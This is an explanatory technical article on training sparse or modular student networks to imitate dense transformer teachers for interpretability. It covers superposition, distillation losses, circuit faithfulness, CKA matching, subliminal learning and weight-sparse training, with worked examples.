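# Distilling dense neural networks into sparse or modular students for interpretability

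## Why replace a dense network with a sparse or modular one

Neural networks learn their behaviour from data, and the people who train them do not choose the resulting computation or, for the most part, understand it. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out this computation from a network's internal parts. One method is to train a second network, the student, to reproduce the original network, the teacher, while forcing the student to have few connections or to divide into separate modules. Researchers then study the student, which should be easier to take apart than the teacher. Showing that a discovery about the student also holds for the teacher is a separate and harder problem.

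The teacher is a dense network, meaning that almost all of its weights (the learned numbers that multiply signals passing between parts) are nonzero. Nearly every part therefore has some influence on nearly every other part.

### What a transformer computes

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. At each position it keeps a running vector of numbers, the residual stream, whose coordinates researchers call channels. Every layer has two sublayers, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and each sublayer reads the residual stream and adds its result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the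 state $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Attention moves information between positions. An attention head scores each position it can attend to by comparing that position's key vector with the current position's query vector. It then turns the scores into weights that sum to one and adds the weighted average of the value vectors to the residual stream. The MLP works on one position at a time and computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate separately. Each of those coordinates is a neuron. A row of $W_1$ determines what makes the neuron fire, and a column of $W_2$ determines what it contributes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes this contribution as the neuron's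 activation times one fixed vector, added to the residual stream.

For example, the line of code `print("hello` needs a double quote to close the string. An early neuron could fire on the opening double quote, and a later attention head could copy that information to the end of the line, where it raises the probability of a matching quote. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) found a mechanism much like this, using two neurons and one attention head, in a transformer with very few nonzero weights.

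### Why single neurons are hard to read

Many neurons in dense models seem to stand for more than one thing. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and they make it hard to label each neuron and trace the model's computation. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire recalls the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of the field by Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), still treated the cause of polysemanticity as an open question.

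The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving the features directions that overlap slightly. Two neurons are enough to see how this could work. Place three features at 120 degrees to one another in the plane:

$$f_1 = (1, 0), \quad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

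A feature's reading is the dot product of the activations with the feature's direction, or zero if that product is negative. When only $f_1$ is present, the three readings are correctly 1, 0 and 0. When $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works well only if features rarely occur together. The first neuron's activation changes with all three features, so anyone who inspects that neuron alone will find it polysemantic.

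A network with three neurons, one per feature, would do the same work without the interference. Gao and colleagues state the hypothesis that a dense model approximates the computation of a much larger, untangled sparse network. On this view, training a sparse student is an attempt to obtain that larger network directly, with many neurons and few connections.

The superposition hypothesis has not been established for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features, so their presence does not prove superposition. In late 2026 several groups went further and argued that neurons had been readable all along. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's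 activation) have one main job. He attributes the messy neurons of early image models to architectural problems and weak tools. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron fired on inputs that looked unrelated, but it contributed the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

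Researchers also disagree about how few neurons matter on a given token. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert-neuron activations in one mixture-of-experts model (described below), and its loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% increase. Within each of the four dense families tested, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the count per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which is a lot of neurons to read even if each one is legible.

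Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, there would still be a reason to train a sparse student, because labels on neurons do not explain the connections between them. In a dense transformer with 4,096 residual channels, each neuron reads from and writes to essentially all of them. If only one weight in a thousand were nonzero, it would read from about four channels and write to about four. According to *Toward Transparent AI*, sparse weights make the relationships between neurons simpler to analyse, but experiments on pruned networks found no gain in the interpretability of the neurons themselves. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) counts a weight as robustly interpretable only if its interpretation reliably holds up on ten held-out slices of text. Most nonzero weights failed this test even in the two sparse models, but about 15% and 10% passed,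 compared with about 1% in a comparable dense model.

A serious alternative is to analyse the dense network directly, without training a second one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) traced subject-verb agreement in the dense model Llama 3.1 8B to about 200 neurons, which were nearly enough to reproduce the behaviour on their own. Such a circuit (a subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out some behaviour) has a major advantage over one found in a student, because it is already part of the teacher. But its connections are less concrete. Each is an estimate of how strongly one neuron influences another, which can vary with the input, whereas a connection in a weight-sparse student is a single nonzero weight that is the same for every input.

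### The distillation loss

Training a student to imitate a teacher is called distillation, and the usual measure of imitation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two networks' output distributions. If the teacher gives token $v$ probability $p_T(v)$ and the student gives it $p_S(v)$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_v p_T(v)\,\ln\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}.$$

The distillation loss is the average of this quantity over many texts and positions. It is zero exactly when the distributions agree everywhere.

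Return to `print("hello` and pretend that only two tokens can come next, a double quote and a single quote. The teacher gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and the student gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The loss at this position is

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.6} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.4} \approx 0.230 - 0.139 = 0.092.$$

Ordinary language-model training ignores the teacher and penalises a model by $-\ln p_S(v)$ for the token $v$ that actually came next. The two losses can disagree about which student is best. Here are three possible students, in a text where the next token was in fact the double quote:

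| Student's probabilities (double, single) | Distillation loss | Ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.20 | 0 | 0.223 |
| 0.60, 0.40 | 0.092 | 0.511 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.429 | 0.010 |

Although the last student predicts the text best, it matches the teacher least closely. Interpretability depends on how well the student reproduces the teacher's behaviour, including the teacher's uncertainty and mistakes, since those also need explaining.

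### What can be sparse

"Sparse" describes several properties, and a network can have one without the others. A layer that connects each of four inputs to each of four neurons has sixteen weights.

Weight sparsity means that most of the weights are exactly zero. If three of sixteen weights are nonzero, the number of nonzero weights, written $L_0$, is 3, and the same three connections are available on every input. Gao and colleagues used as few as about one nonzero weight in a thousand.

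Activation sparsity means that few neurons are nonzero on any one input. All sixteen weights could be nonzero even if an opening quote makes only the second neuron fire and an opening bracket only the fourth. This leaves fewer neurons to examine for each input, but each neuron that fires still depends on all four input values. Networks can also get around the constraint in a known way. An earlier design, the softmax linear unit, made neurons compete so that strong ones suppressed weak ones. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the suppressed neurons still carried many mixed features at low magnitude, and a later normalisation step could amplify them again.

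Sparse attention limits the positions from which a head draws information. At the end of a ten-token quoted string, an ordinary head might spread its attention over all ten tokens, while a sparse one might attend only to the opening quote. The weight matrices that produce this pattern may still be completely dense.

A modular network consists of groups of units with few connections between groups. For example, two layers of eight neurons could each be split in half, with all sixteen weights kept within each pair of halves and one weight connecting the two pairs. This network has 33 nonzero weights out of a possible 64, so it is clearly modular but not very sparse. Räuker and colleagues distinguish "hard" modularity, where the designer builds separate branches into the architecture, from "soft" modularity, where modules stay connected but compete for access to information.

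In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. With eight experts of a million weights each and two experts per token, each token uses two million of the eight million weights. Gao and colleagues still class these models as weight-dense because all their weights are nonzero. An expert can serve as a module, since it runs only on some inputs, but routing does not simplify the connections inside it. Routing may also make the neurons inside an expert look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons looked unusually selective on the tokens the router sent them, and almost as selective when a generic clustering algorithm sorted the tokens instead.

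### Three grades of match

A low distillation loss shows that the student's outputs match the teacher's on the texts tested. This is the weakest kind of match, and two networks can achieve it with different computations. Suppose the teacher closes strings by copying the type of the opening quote. Suppose also that in all the training text, strings after `print(` use double quotes and strings after `open(` use single quotes. A student could then ignore the opening quote, choose the closing quote from the function name, and still have zero distillation loss on this text.

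A stronger requirement is that one simple map can turn the teacher's activations at a given depth into the student's, and another can turn them back, both with little error. This pair of maps is called a bridge. The function-name student might well meet this requirement too. The opening quote is one of its input tokens, so its residual stream can carry the quote's type at that position, and a bridge can translate that information even if the student never uses it.

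What exposes the difference is an intervention. Run each network on `print("hello`, but replace the internal value that represents the quote type with the value it takes on a single-quoted string. This is an interchange intervention. The teacher now predicts a single quote, while the student carries on predicting a double one. To state the requirement in general, let $T(x; x')$ be the teacher's output on input $x$ when one internal value comes from a run on $x'$, and let $S(x; x')$ be the student's output after the matching replacement. The strongest grade of match requires

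$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T(x; x') \,\|\, S(x; x')\big) \approx 0$$

for many pairs of inputs and many choices of internal value. When $x' = x$ the replacement changes nothing, and the condition reduces to matching outputs. In practice nobody can try every intervention, so a student passes only with respect to those that someone has tried.

### True of the student, true of the teacher

After training comes a further step at which things can go wrong. The researcher extracts a circuit from the student and says that this circuit produces the behaviour. Circuit faithfulness is the question of whether that statement is true of the student. A common test keeps the circuit running and fixes everything outside it at its average activation, which is called mean ablation. With $m$ some measure of performance, such as the gap between the scores of the right and the wrong token, Arora and colleagues define

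$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C) - m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M) - m(\varnothing)]},$$

where $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit intact, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node ablated. If the gap is 4 in the full student, 0 with everything ablated and 3.8 with the circuit alone, then faithfulness is 0.95.

Teacher correspondence means that the student's mechanism is also the one the teacher uses. It can fail even when the other criteria are met, as the function-name student shows. A researcher might extract a simple circuit from that student, running from the function name to the closing quote, and measure a faithfulness of 0.95 or higher. The circuit would correctly describe how the student works but not how the teacher does, and no further ablation inside the student would reveal the mismatch.

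The opposite failure occurs when the student matches the teacher but the researcher misidentifies the student's circuit. Suppose the student copies the opening quote just as the teacher does and responds to every intervention in the same way. The researcher picks out a neuron that fires reliably on opening quotes but whose output no later part of the network uses. When only this neuron's circuit is left running, the student's predictions fall to chance and faithfulness is near zero. The student is still a good stand-in for the teacher, but the researcher needs to redo the description of it.

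We can't settle either question by how tidy a circuit looks. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that several interpretability methods, including causal ones, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights that have learned nothing. They compare this weakness to that of a brain-imaging study, the source of their title, in which standard analyses found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish.

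Barez and colleagues call the gap between a substitute and its original the proxy fidelity problem. They say it matters most when an auditor searches a student for a circuit that produces deception and finds none. Even if the search was flawless, the teacher could still contain such a circuit, because it may arrive at the same outputs by a different computation.

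## Deciding what the student must match: outputs or internal parts

Before training a student, researchers have to choose its loss. The simplest choice is the distillation loss on its own, which compares only the two networks' output distributions. The alternative is to add a penalty for internal differences:

$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} d\big(a^T_i, a^S_j\big).$$

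Here $a^T_i$ is the activation of some part of the teacher, $a^S_j$ is the activation of the student part paired with it, $d$ measures how much they differ, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the internal penalty. With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary output distillation.

Setting $\lambda = 0$ avoids having to decide which part of the student corresponds to which part of the teacher. This is useful for a sparse or modular student, which may have many more neurons than the teacher and a very different layout. But training only on outputs permits students like the one whose closing quote depended on the function name. An internal penalty can exclude some of these students only if the student's parts are sensibly paired with the teacher's.

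### How closely students match outputs

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested whether student image classifiers can easily match their teachers' outputs given enough data. They distinguished fidelity, meaning how closely a student's predictions match its teacher's, from accuracy on new data. Their cleanest experiments used self-distillation, where the student has the same architecture as the teacher, so a perfect student must exist because the student could have the same weights as the teacher.

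A small network trained on handwritten digits agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images. But a ResNet-56, a deeper image network, agreed with its teacher on fewer than 80% of test images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, even after the researchers had enlarged the training set with synthetic images. When they used five networks together as the teacher, the best data augmentation brought agreement to 86%. Even that figure overstates how closely the student copied its teacher, because students of a completely different teacher often agreed with the original one nearly as well. Much of the agreement came from both networks classifying the same images correctly.

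The main cause was optimisation. The students failed to match their teachers even on the training images. In a smaller ResNet-20, agreement on those images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and only 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the mixture, training ended in a poor solution, but at 37.5% agreement jumped to nearly 100%.

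Later work has not solved the problem. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) varied the amount of training data in self-distillation, and fidelity never reached 100%. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher. A high benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that a student matches its teacher. Anyone using the student to explain the teacher should measure the distillation loss on the inputs the explanation covers, since a circuit in the student cannot explain a teacher's prediction that the student does not make.

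### What happens to the teacher's circuits

*Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of circuits before and after distillation. The teacher was GPT-2, with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, and the student was DistilGPT2, with 6 layers and 82 million parameters. Both models are dense. The student's training combined a distillation loss on the outputs with the ordinary language-modelling loss.

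The main task was to continue a number sequence scattered among filler words, so that after 1, 2, 3 and 4 the network should predict 5. Haskins and Adams measured the logit difference, the network's raw score for the correct number minus its score for the last number in the prompt. They replaced the activations of each attention head and MLP with averages from corrupted prompts, and kept every component whose replacement reduced the logit difference by at least 20%. These circuits retained about 81% of the logit difference in the teacher and 80% in the student. Removing the circuits and keeping everything else reduced the logit difference to below zero in both models.

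They then worked out what each head did from its attention pattern, and checked the roles by patching activations between runs and by training simple classifiers on them. Three of the teacher's four main heads had a counterpart in the student. Layers and heads are numbered from zero:

| Role | Teacher head | Student head | Logit difference lost in teacher | Lost in student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
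| Attends to earlier similar items, mainly the previous number | Layer 1, head 5 | None found | 27.8% | n/a |
| Detects the numbers | Layer 4, head 4 | Layer 2, head 4 | 33.2% | 87.7% |
| Moves them to the end of the prompt | Layer 7, head 11 | Layer 3, head 11 | 41.6% | 72.8% |
| Finds the successor | Layer 9, head 1 | Layer 4, head 1 | 34.9% | 77.6% |

The MLPs changed too. In the teacher, the MLPs in layers 9 and 10 help compute the next number. The student's layer-4 MLP resembles both (cosine similarities of 0.63 and 0.69), and Haskins and Adams conclude that it combines their functions. The teacher's layer-8 MLP pushes the prediction towards repeating the last number, which slightly hurts performance, and the student has no clear equivalent. The final MLPs of the two networks are similar on most tokens but differ sharply on the first one.

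The last two columns of the table show how much more the student depends on single heads. Removing one component reduced the logit difference by an average of 3.1% in GPT-2 and 12.2% in DistilGPT2. The corresponding drops were 6.3% in the language model BERT and 16.9% in its student DistilBERT, and 0.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.2% in a 4-billion-parameter student. Haskins and Adams attribute the students' larger drops to the loss of backup components. Size may explain part of the difference, since a six-layer network trained without a teacher might be just as fragile.

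This fragility can mislead interpretability researchers. The student's circuit is easier to find because each head matters more. Like the teacher, the student has a successor head, and a researcher who removed it from the student would conclude that the behaviour mostly depends on it. But removing the teacher's successor head leaves about two thirds of the logit difference, so the researcher would overestimate how much the teacher depends on that head.

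Some circuits do not survive distillation. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) tested the same two networks on prompts such as "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", where the answer should be "Anna". GPT-2 was right 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT2 35.2%, which is worse than picking one of the two names at random. For this task, GPT-2 uses "name mover" heads in layers 9 to 11, which attend to the recipient's name and copy it. No head in DistilGPT2 did this. The second task was to complete a date range with a year later than its starting year. Accuracy fell only from 94.0% for GPT-2 to 87.3% for DistilGPT2, and one student head had almost the same attention pattern as the teacher's main comparison head (a mean correlation of 0.945).

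Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that a circuit survives distillation if its steps fit into the student's fewer layers. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from two circuits in one pair of networks, and for the circuit that survived, they did not verify the whole chain of steps in the student.

The student probably has the surviving heads simply because it started with copies of them. Faumi and Sumanathilaka note that DistilGPT2's developers initialised it from every other layer of GPT-2. All three matched heads in the table kept their head number, although each layer has twelve heads. The comparison head, for example, moved from layer 9, head 1 to layer 4, head 1, the same pair that Haskins and Adams found for successors. Layers 4, 7 and 9 are not strictly alternate, so the copying would have to have skipped two layers at one point. On the name task, where the student fails, only one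 of the four heads that Haskins and Adams matched kept its number. If the student did start with copies, the surviving circuits are weak evidence that output training can recreate a teacher's mechanism in a student that starts without it.

### Putting a number on internal similarity

Comparing circuits by hand is slow, so Haskins and Adams also propose an automatic alignment score. Each component $c$ gets an influence $I(c)$ between 0 and 1, which is the drop in logit difference when it is removed, divided by the largest such drop in that network. Each teacher component $c_T$ is then paired with the most similar student component $c_S$ of the same type, where $S(c_T, c_S)$ is a cosine similarity computed from their activations. With $M$ the set of pairs, the score is

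$$A = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(c_T,c_S)\in M} S(c_T,c_S)\,\big(1 - |I_T(c_T) - I_S(c_S)|\big).$$

A pair with similarity 0.9 and influences of 0.8 and 0.3 contributes $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$.

On number sequences, the score was 0.978 for the Llama pair, 0.945 for the GPT-2 pair and 0.887 for the BERT pair. GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which are not teacher and student, scored 0.765. Adding noise to the student's activations lowered the score, as it should. BERT and DistilBERT were closer in logit difference than GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 were, but less similar internally, which task performance alone would not show.

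The absolute scores are hard to trust, though. GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 scored 0.918 on the name task even though DistilGPT2 cannot do it. The formula averages over every component of the teacher, and most components have little influence on any one task in either network, so their influence matches almost automatically. GPT-2 has 144 heads and 12 MLPs. If the ten most important components added nothing to the sum and the other 146 added 0.97 each, the score would still be 0.91. The GPT-2 pair's score also ranged from 0.81 to 0.95 when Haskins and Adams varied how they normalised influence and paired components, although the order of the three teacher–student pairs never changed. The score is therefore better suited to ranking students than to establishing that a particular student matches its teacher.

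### Training chosen heads to match

In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) included internal similarity in the loss. They used Llama 3 8B as the teacher and the 1B and 3B models of the same family as students. They took attention heads that earlier methods could identify as part of the teacher's circuit for a task and trained the corresponding student heads to behave similarly.

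This needs a measure that works for networks of different widths, whose coordinates have no natural correspondence. Wadhwa and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which asks whether two sets of activations treat the same inputs as similar to one another. Run $m$ inputs through both networks, and stack the student head's activations as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the teacher head's as the rows of $Y$. The matrices $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ then hold the dot product between every pair of inputs, as each head represents them. With the centring matrix $H = I - \frac{1}{m}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, which subtracts averages, define

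$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{(m-1)^2}, \qquad \mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}.$$

CKA runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either set of activations leaves it unchanged.

CKA ignores differences in scale, and it can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. In the quote example, a teacher head outputs $+1$ for double quotes and $-1$ for single quotes. The data has four prompts, in which `print(` and `open(` are each followed once by a double quote and once by a single quote. A student head that outputs $+3$ and $-3$ on the same prompts has a CKA of 1 with the teacher head, while one that outputs $+1$ for `print(` and $-1$ for `open(` has a CKA of 0. But if the data only pairs `print(` with double quotes and `open(` with single quotes, the function-name head also has a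 CKA of 1 with the teacher head, so training with an internal CKA penalty on this data would not correct it.

The other problem is choosing the pairs. Wadhwa and colleagues removed heads one at a time, by mean ablation, and compared the effects on accuracy. Let $P_S$ be the intact student's accuracy, and let $P_S(h_s)$ and $P_T(h_t)$ be the accuracies of the student without head $h_s$ and the teacher without head $h_t$. They define the two impacts as

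$$\Delta_S(h_s) = P_S - P_S(h_s), \qquad \Delta_T(h_t) = P_S - P_T(h_t),$$

and pair each student head with the teacher head whose impact is closest. Both definitions use the student's baseline, so it cancels in the comparison, and the distance is just $|P_T(h_t) - P_S(h_s)|$. The rule therefore pairs heads whose removal leaves the two networks about equally accurate, which is not the same as pairing equally important heads. If a student with accuracy 0.72 loses 0.03 without some head, the ideal partner in a teacher with accuracy 0.85 is a head that costs it 0.16. If no teacher head costs that much, the student head goes to whichever one costs the most. Two heads with quite different jobs can also have the same effect on accuracy. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the mapping is a heuristic.

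The full loss adds $\lambda\,(1 - \mathrm{CKA})$ for each pair, with $\lambda = 0.5$, to the usual loss on the teacher's answers. Training changed only the student's circuit heads, 11–15% of all its heads. The first task was entity tracking, in which the prompt lists which object is in which box and the network must name the contents of one box. The teacher's accuracy was 0.85. For the 3B student, Wadhwa and colleagues report:

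| Training | Whole student | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| The same, plus CKA on random head pairs | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The same, plus CKA on whole layers | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| The same, plus CKA on matched heads | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Training all weights on the teacher's full output distribution also gave 0.78, so the gain does not come from the baseline lacking that information. Pairing heads at random did worse than no training, so a bad internal target is worse than none. Matching whole layers is a more informative comparison because it needs no pairing of heads, and it still reached 0.79. Matching heads scored 0.03 higher, a statistically significant difference. On a second task, about what a character in a story believes, the 3B student reached 0.65 with matched heads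 and 0.63 with whole layers, a difference that was not significant.

Better accuracy doesn't establish that the student now works like the teacher, so Wadhwa and colleagues looked inside the 1B entity-tracking students on held-out prompts:

| Measure | Before training | Teacher's answers only | With matched-head CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CKA of paired heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention to the correct object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
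| Rank correlation of causal scores | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

The rise in CKA is the least surprising result because training maximised it directly, though CKA with unpaired teacher heads stayed at 0.30–0.35. Attention was not part of the loss, but that measurement covers only three pairs of heads. The last row is the best evidence. The researchers replaced each head's activation with its value on a corrupted prompt, measured how much the correct answer's score fell, and compared the ranking of student heads by this drop with the ranking of their teacher partners. A correlation of 0.55 means that important heads in one network tend to have important partners in the other, with many exceptions. It does not show that paired heads carry the same information. Showing that would require interchange interventions in both networks.

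CKA alone could not show whether a student head did the same job as a teacher head. In the study by Faumi and Sumanathilaka, the student heads that best matched GPT-2's name movers had CKA values of up to about 0.5 with them, but none did a name mover's job.

Circuit distillation is of limited use for explaining an unfamiliar teacher because the teacher's circuit must already be known. The student must also have a weak version of the ability, so that there is something to pair with the teacher's circuit. Wadhwa and colleagues add that the relevant circuit for general next-token prediction might span most of the model, which would defeat the purpose. Their students are also dense, so even a perfect transfer would leave the connections as hard to read as before. The whole-layer result is more promising here because it requires less knowledge of the teacher's parts. Bridge losses, which train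 maps between the two networks' residual streams, also work at the level of layers.

### When teacher and student start from the same weights

A student can also become similar to its teacher without a penalty on internal differences, if the two networks began from the same weights. Much of the evidence comes from subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They gave a language model a preference, such as one for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers often acquired the preference, although the data never mentioned owls.

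Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this, and a simplified version with squared error shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose both networks start at weights $\theta_0$, and training moves the teacher a small distance to $\theta_0 + \Delta$. On any input, their outputs then differ by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the derivative of the output with respect to the weights. One gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The dot product of this step with the teacher's own movement is

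$$\Delta^\top \big(\eta J^\top J \Delta\big) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

So the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the two networks start from different weights, the difference in their outputs is not $J\Delta$, and the argument fails.

*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) demonstrates this in a small network that classifies digits. The student saw only random noise and learned to match three extra outputs unrelated to digits, yet it classified 54.3% of real digits correctly (chance is 10%). As the researchers moved the teacher's starting weights away from the student's, the student's accuracy fell along with the CKA between the two networks (correlation 0.98). When a high learning rate carried the teacher too far from the shared starting weights, the student performed at chance, even though the teacher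 was still 94.8% accurate.

In language models, sharing initial weights greatly increases transfer from teacher to student but is not strictly necessary for it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students on number sequences and counted how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control. For small Pythia models, this happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same model, 47% when they shared only their initial weights, and 19% when they differed in both initial weights and the order of training data. Among these successful runs, the typical effect was 35, 6 and 0.8 percentage points, respectively. In OLMo models, however, sharing the training data produced slightly more transfer than sharing the initial weights.

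Abilities can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated instructions. Students trained on those answers gained 16.8 percentage points in letter counting if they shared the teacher's base model, and essentially nothing if they didn't. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

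Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it vanished when they trained all of the student's weights. It appeared only with LoRA, a method that restricts each weight update to a small number of directions, and was strongest at intermediate numbers of directions. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute this. After tuning the learning rate separately for each setting, they found that transfer almost always rose as the number of directions fell. A student limited to one direction named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that could change all its weights. Penalising the size of the update and using more data also strengthened transfer. The effect is therefore not limited to LoRA, but giving the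 teacher and student the same initial weights does not guarantee it in ordinary training.

This helps to explain a negative result from Stanton and colleagues, who started some students from the teacher's initial weights. Compared with students that started from random weights, these had slightly higher CKA with the teacher in the first stage of the network (0.951 versus 0.939) but about the same agreement with it on test images (77.1% versus 77.2%). The theorem covers only small changes to the weights, and these networks trained for hundreds of passes over the data. Students matched the teacher almost perfectly only when they started close to its final weights. A weight-sparse student that starts from random weights has neither advantage, so its resemblance to the teacher has to come almost entirely from training.

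## Training a student with few nonzero weights

A sparse student has to learn its teacher's behaviour while nearly all of its weights stay at zero. The leading procedure for keeping them at zero comes from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained most of their models without a teacher, using the ordinary language-modelling loss on Python code. But the procedure works with any differentiable loss, and they also used it to train a few students alongside a dense teacher.

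Some methods get few connections by leaving the weights dense and training a separate set of features that influence one another sparsely. Setting weights to zero is stricter, but Leo Gao explains in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that a zero weight guarantees the interaction is absent. It also avoids interference weights, which link unrelated features as a side effect of superposition. Gao describes the drawback as "a terrible cost" in training.

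### The network and its data

The models are transformers similar to GPT-2. Most have 8 layers and 2,048 residual channels, and read up to 256 tokens at a time. OpenAI's language models generated the training data, which is 35 billion tokens of Python code. Ten billion of these tokens are especially simple and repetitive, which Gao and colleagues hoped would make circuits easier to find in small models.

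The constraint covers all weight matrices, biases and token embeddings, with one exception described below. This lets the researchers widen a network without changing $L_0$, the number of nonzero weights.

### One training step

Each step begins with an ordinary update from AdamW, a standard optimiser. For every weight, AdamW keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, the update is

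$$W \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,W - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda = 0.1$ pulls all weights slightly towards zero, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ reduces the steps of weights with small gradients. The procedure then keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries.

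Take a 3×3 matrix that may keep three entries. Each row holds the incoming weights of one neuron. Let $\eta = 0.1$ and suppose that

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.90 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.50 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.08 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{m}{\sqrt v+\varepsilon} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & -0.2 & 0.1 \\ 0.5 & -0.4 & -0.9 \\ 0 & 0.1 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

AdamW multiplies $W$ by 0.99 and subtracts a tenth of the second matrix. Keeping the three largest entries then gives the new weights:

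$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.861 & 0.020 & -0.010 \\ -0.050 & -0.455 & 0.090 \\ 0 & -0.010 & 0.019 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.861 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.455 & 0.090 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second neuron has gained a connection and the third has lost its only one. The new connection could form only because AdamW also updates the zero weights. Gao and colleagues keep gradients and running averages for all weights, so a zero weight builds up momentum if its gradient keeps pointing the same way. But its value returns to zero whenever it is too small to be kept, as happened to the −0.050 in the example, so it has to exceed a surviving weight in magnitude in a single step. A step is at most about as large as the learning rate, which means new connections can only replace weak ones.

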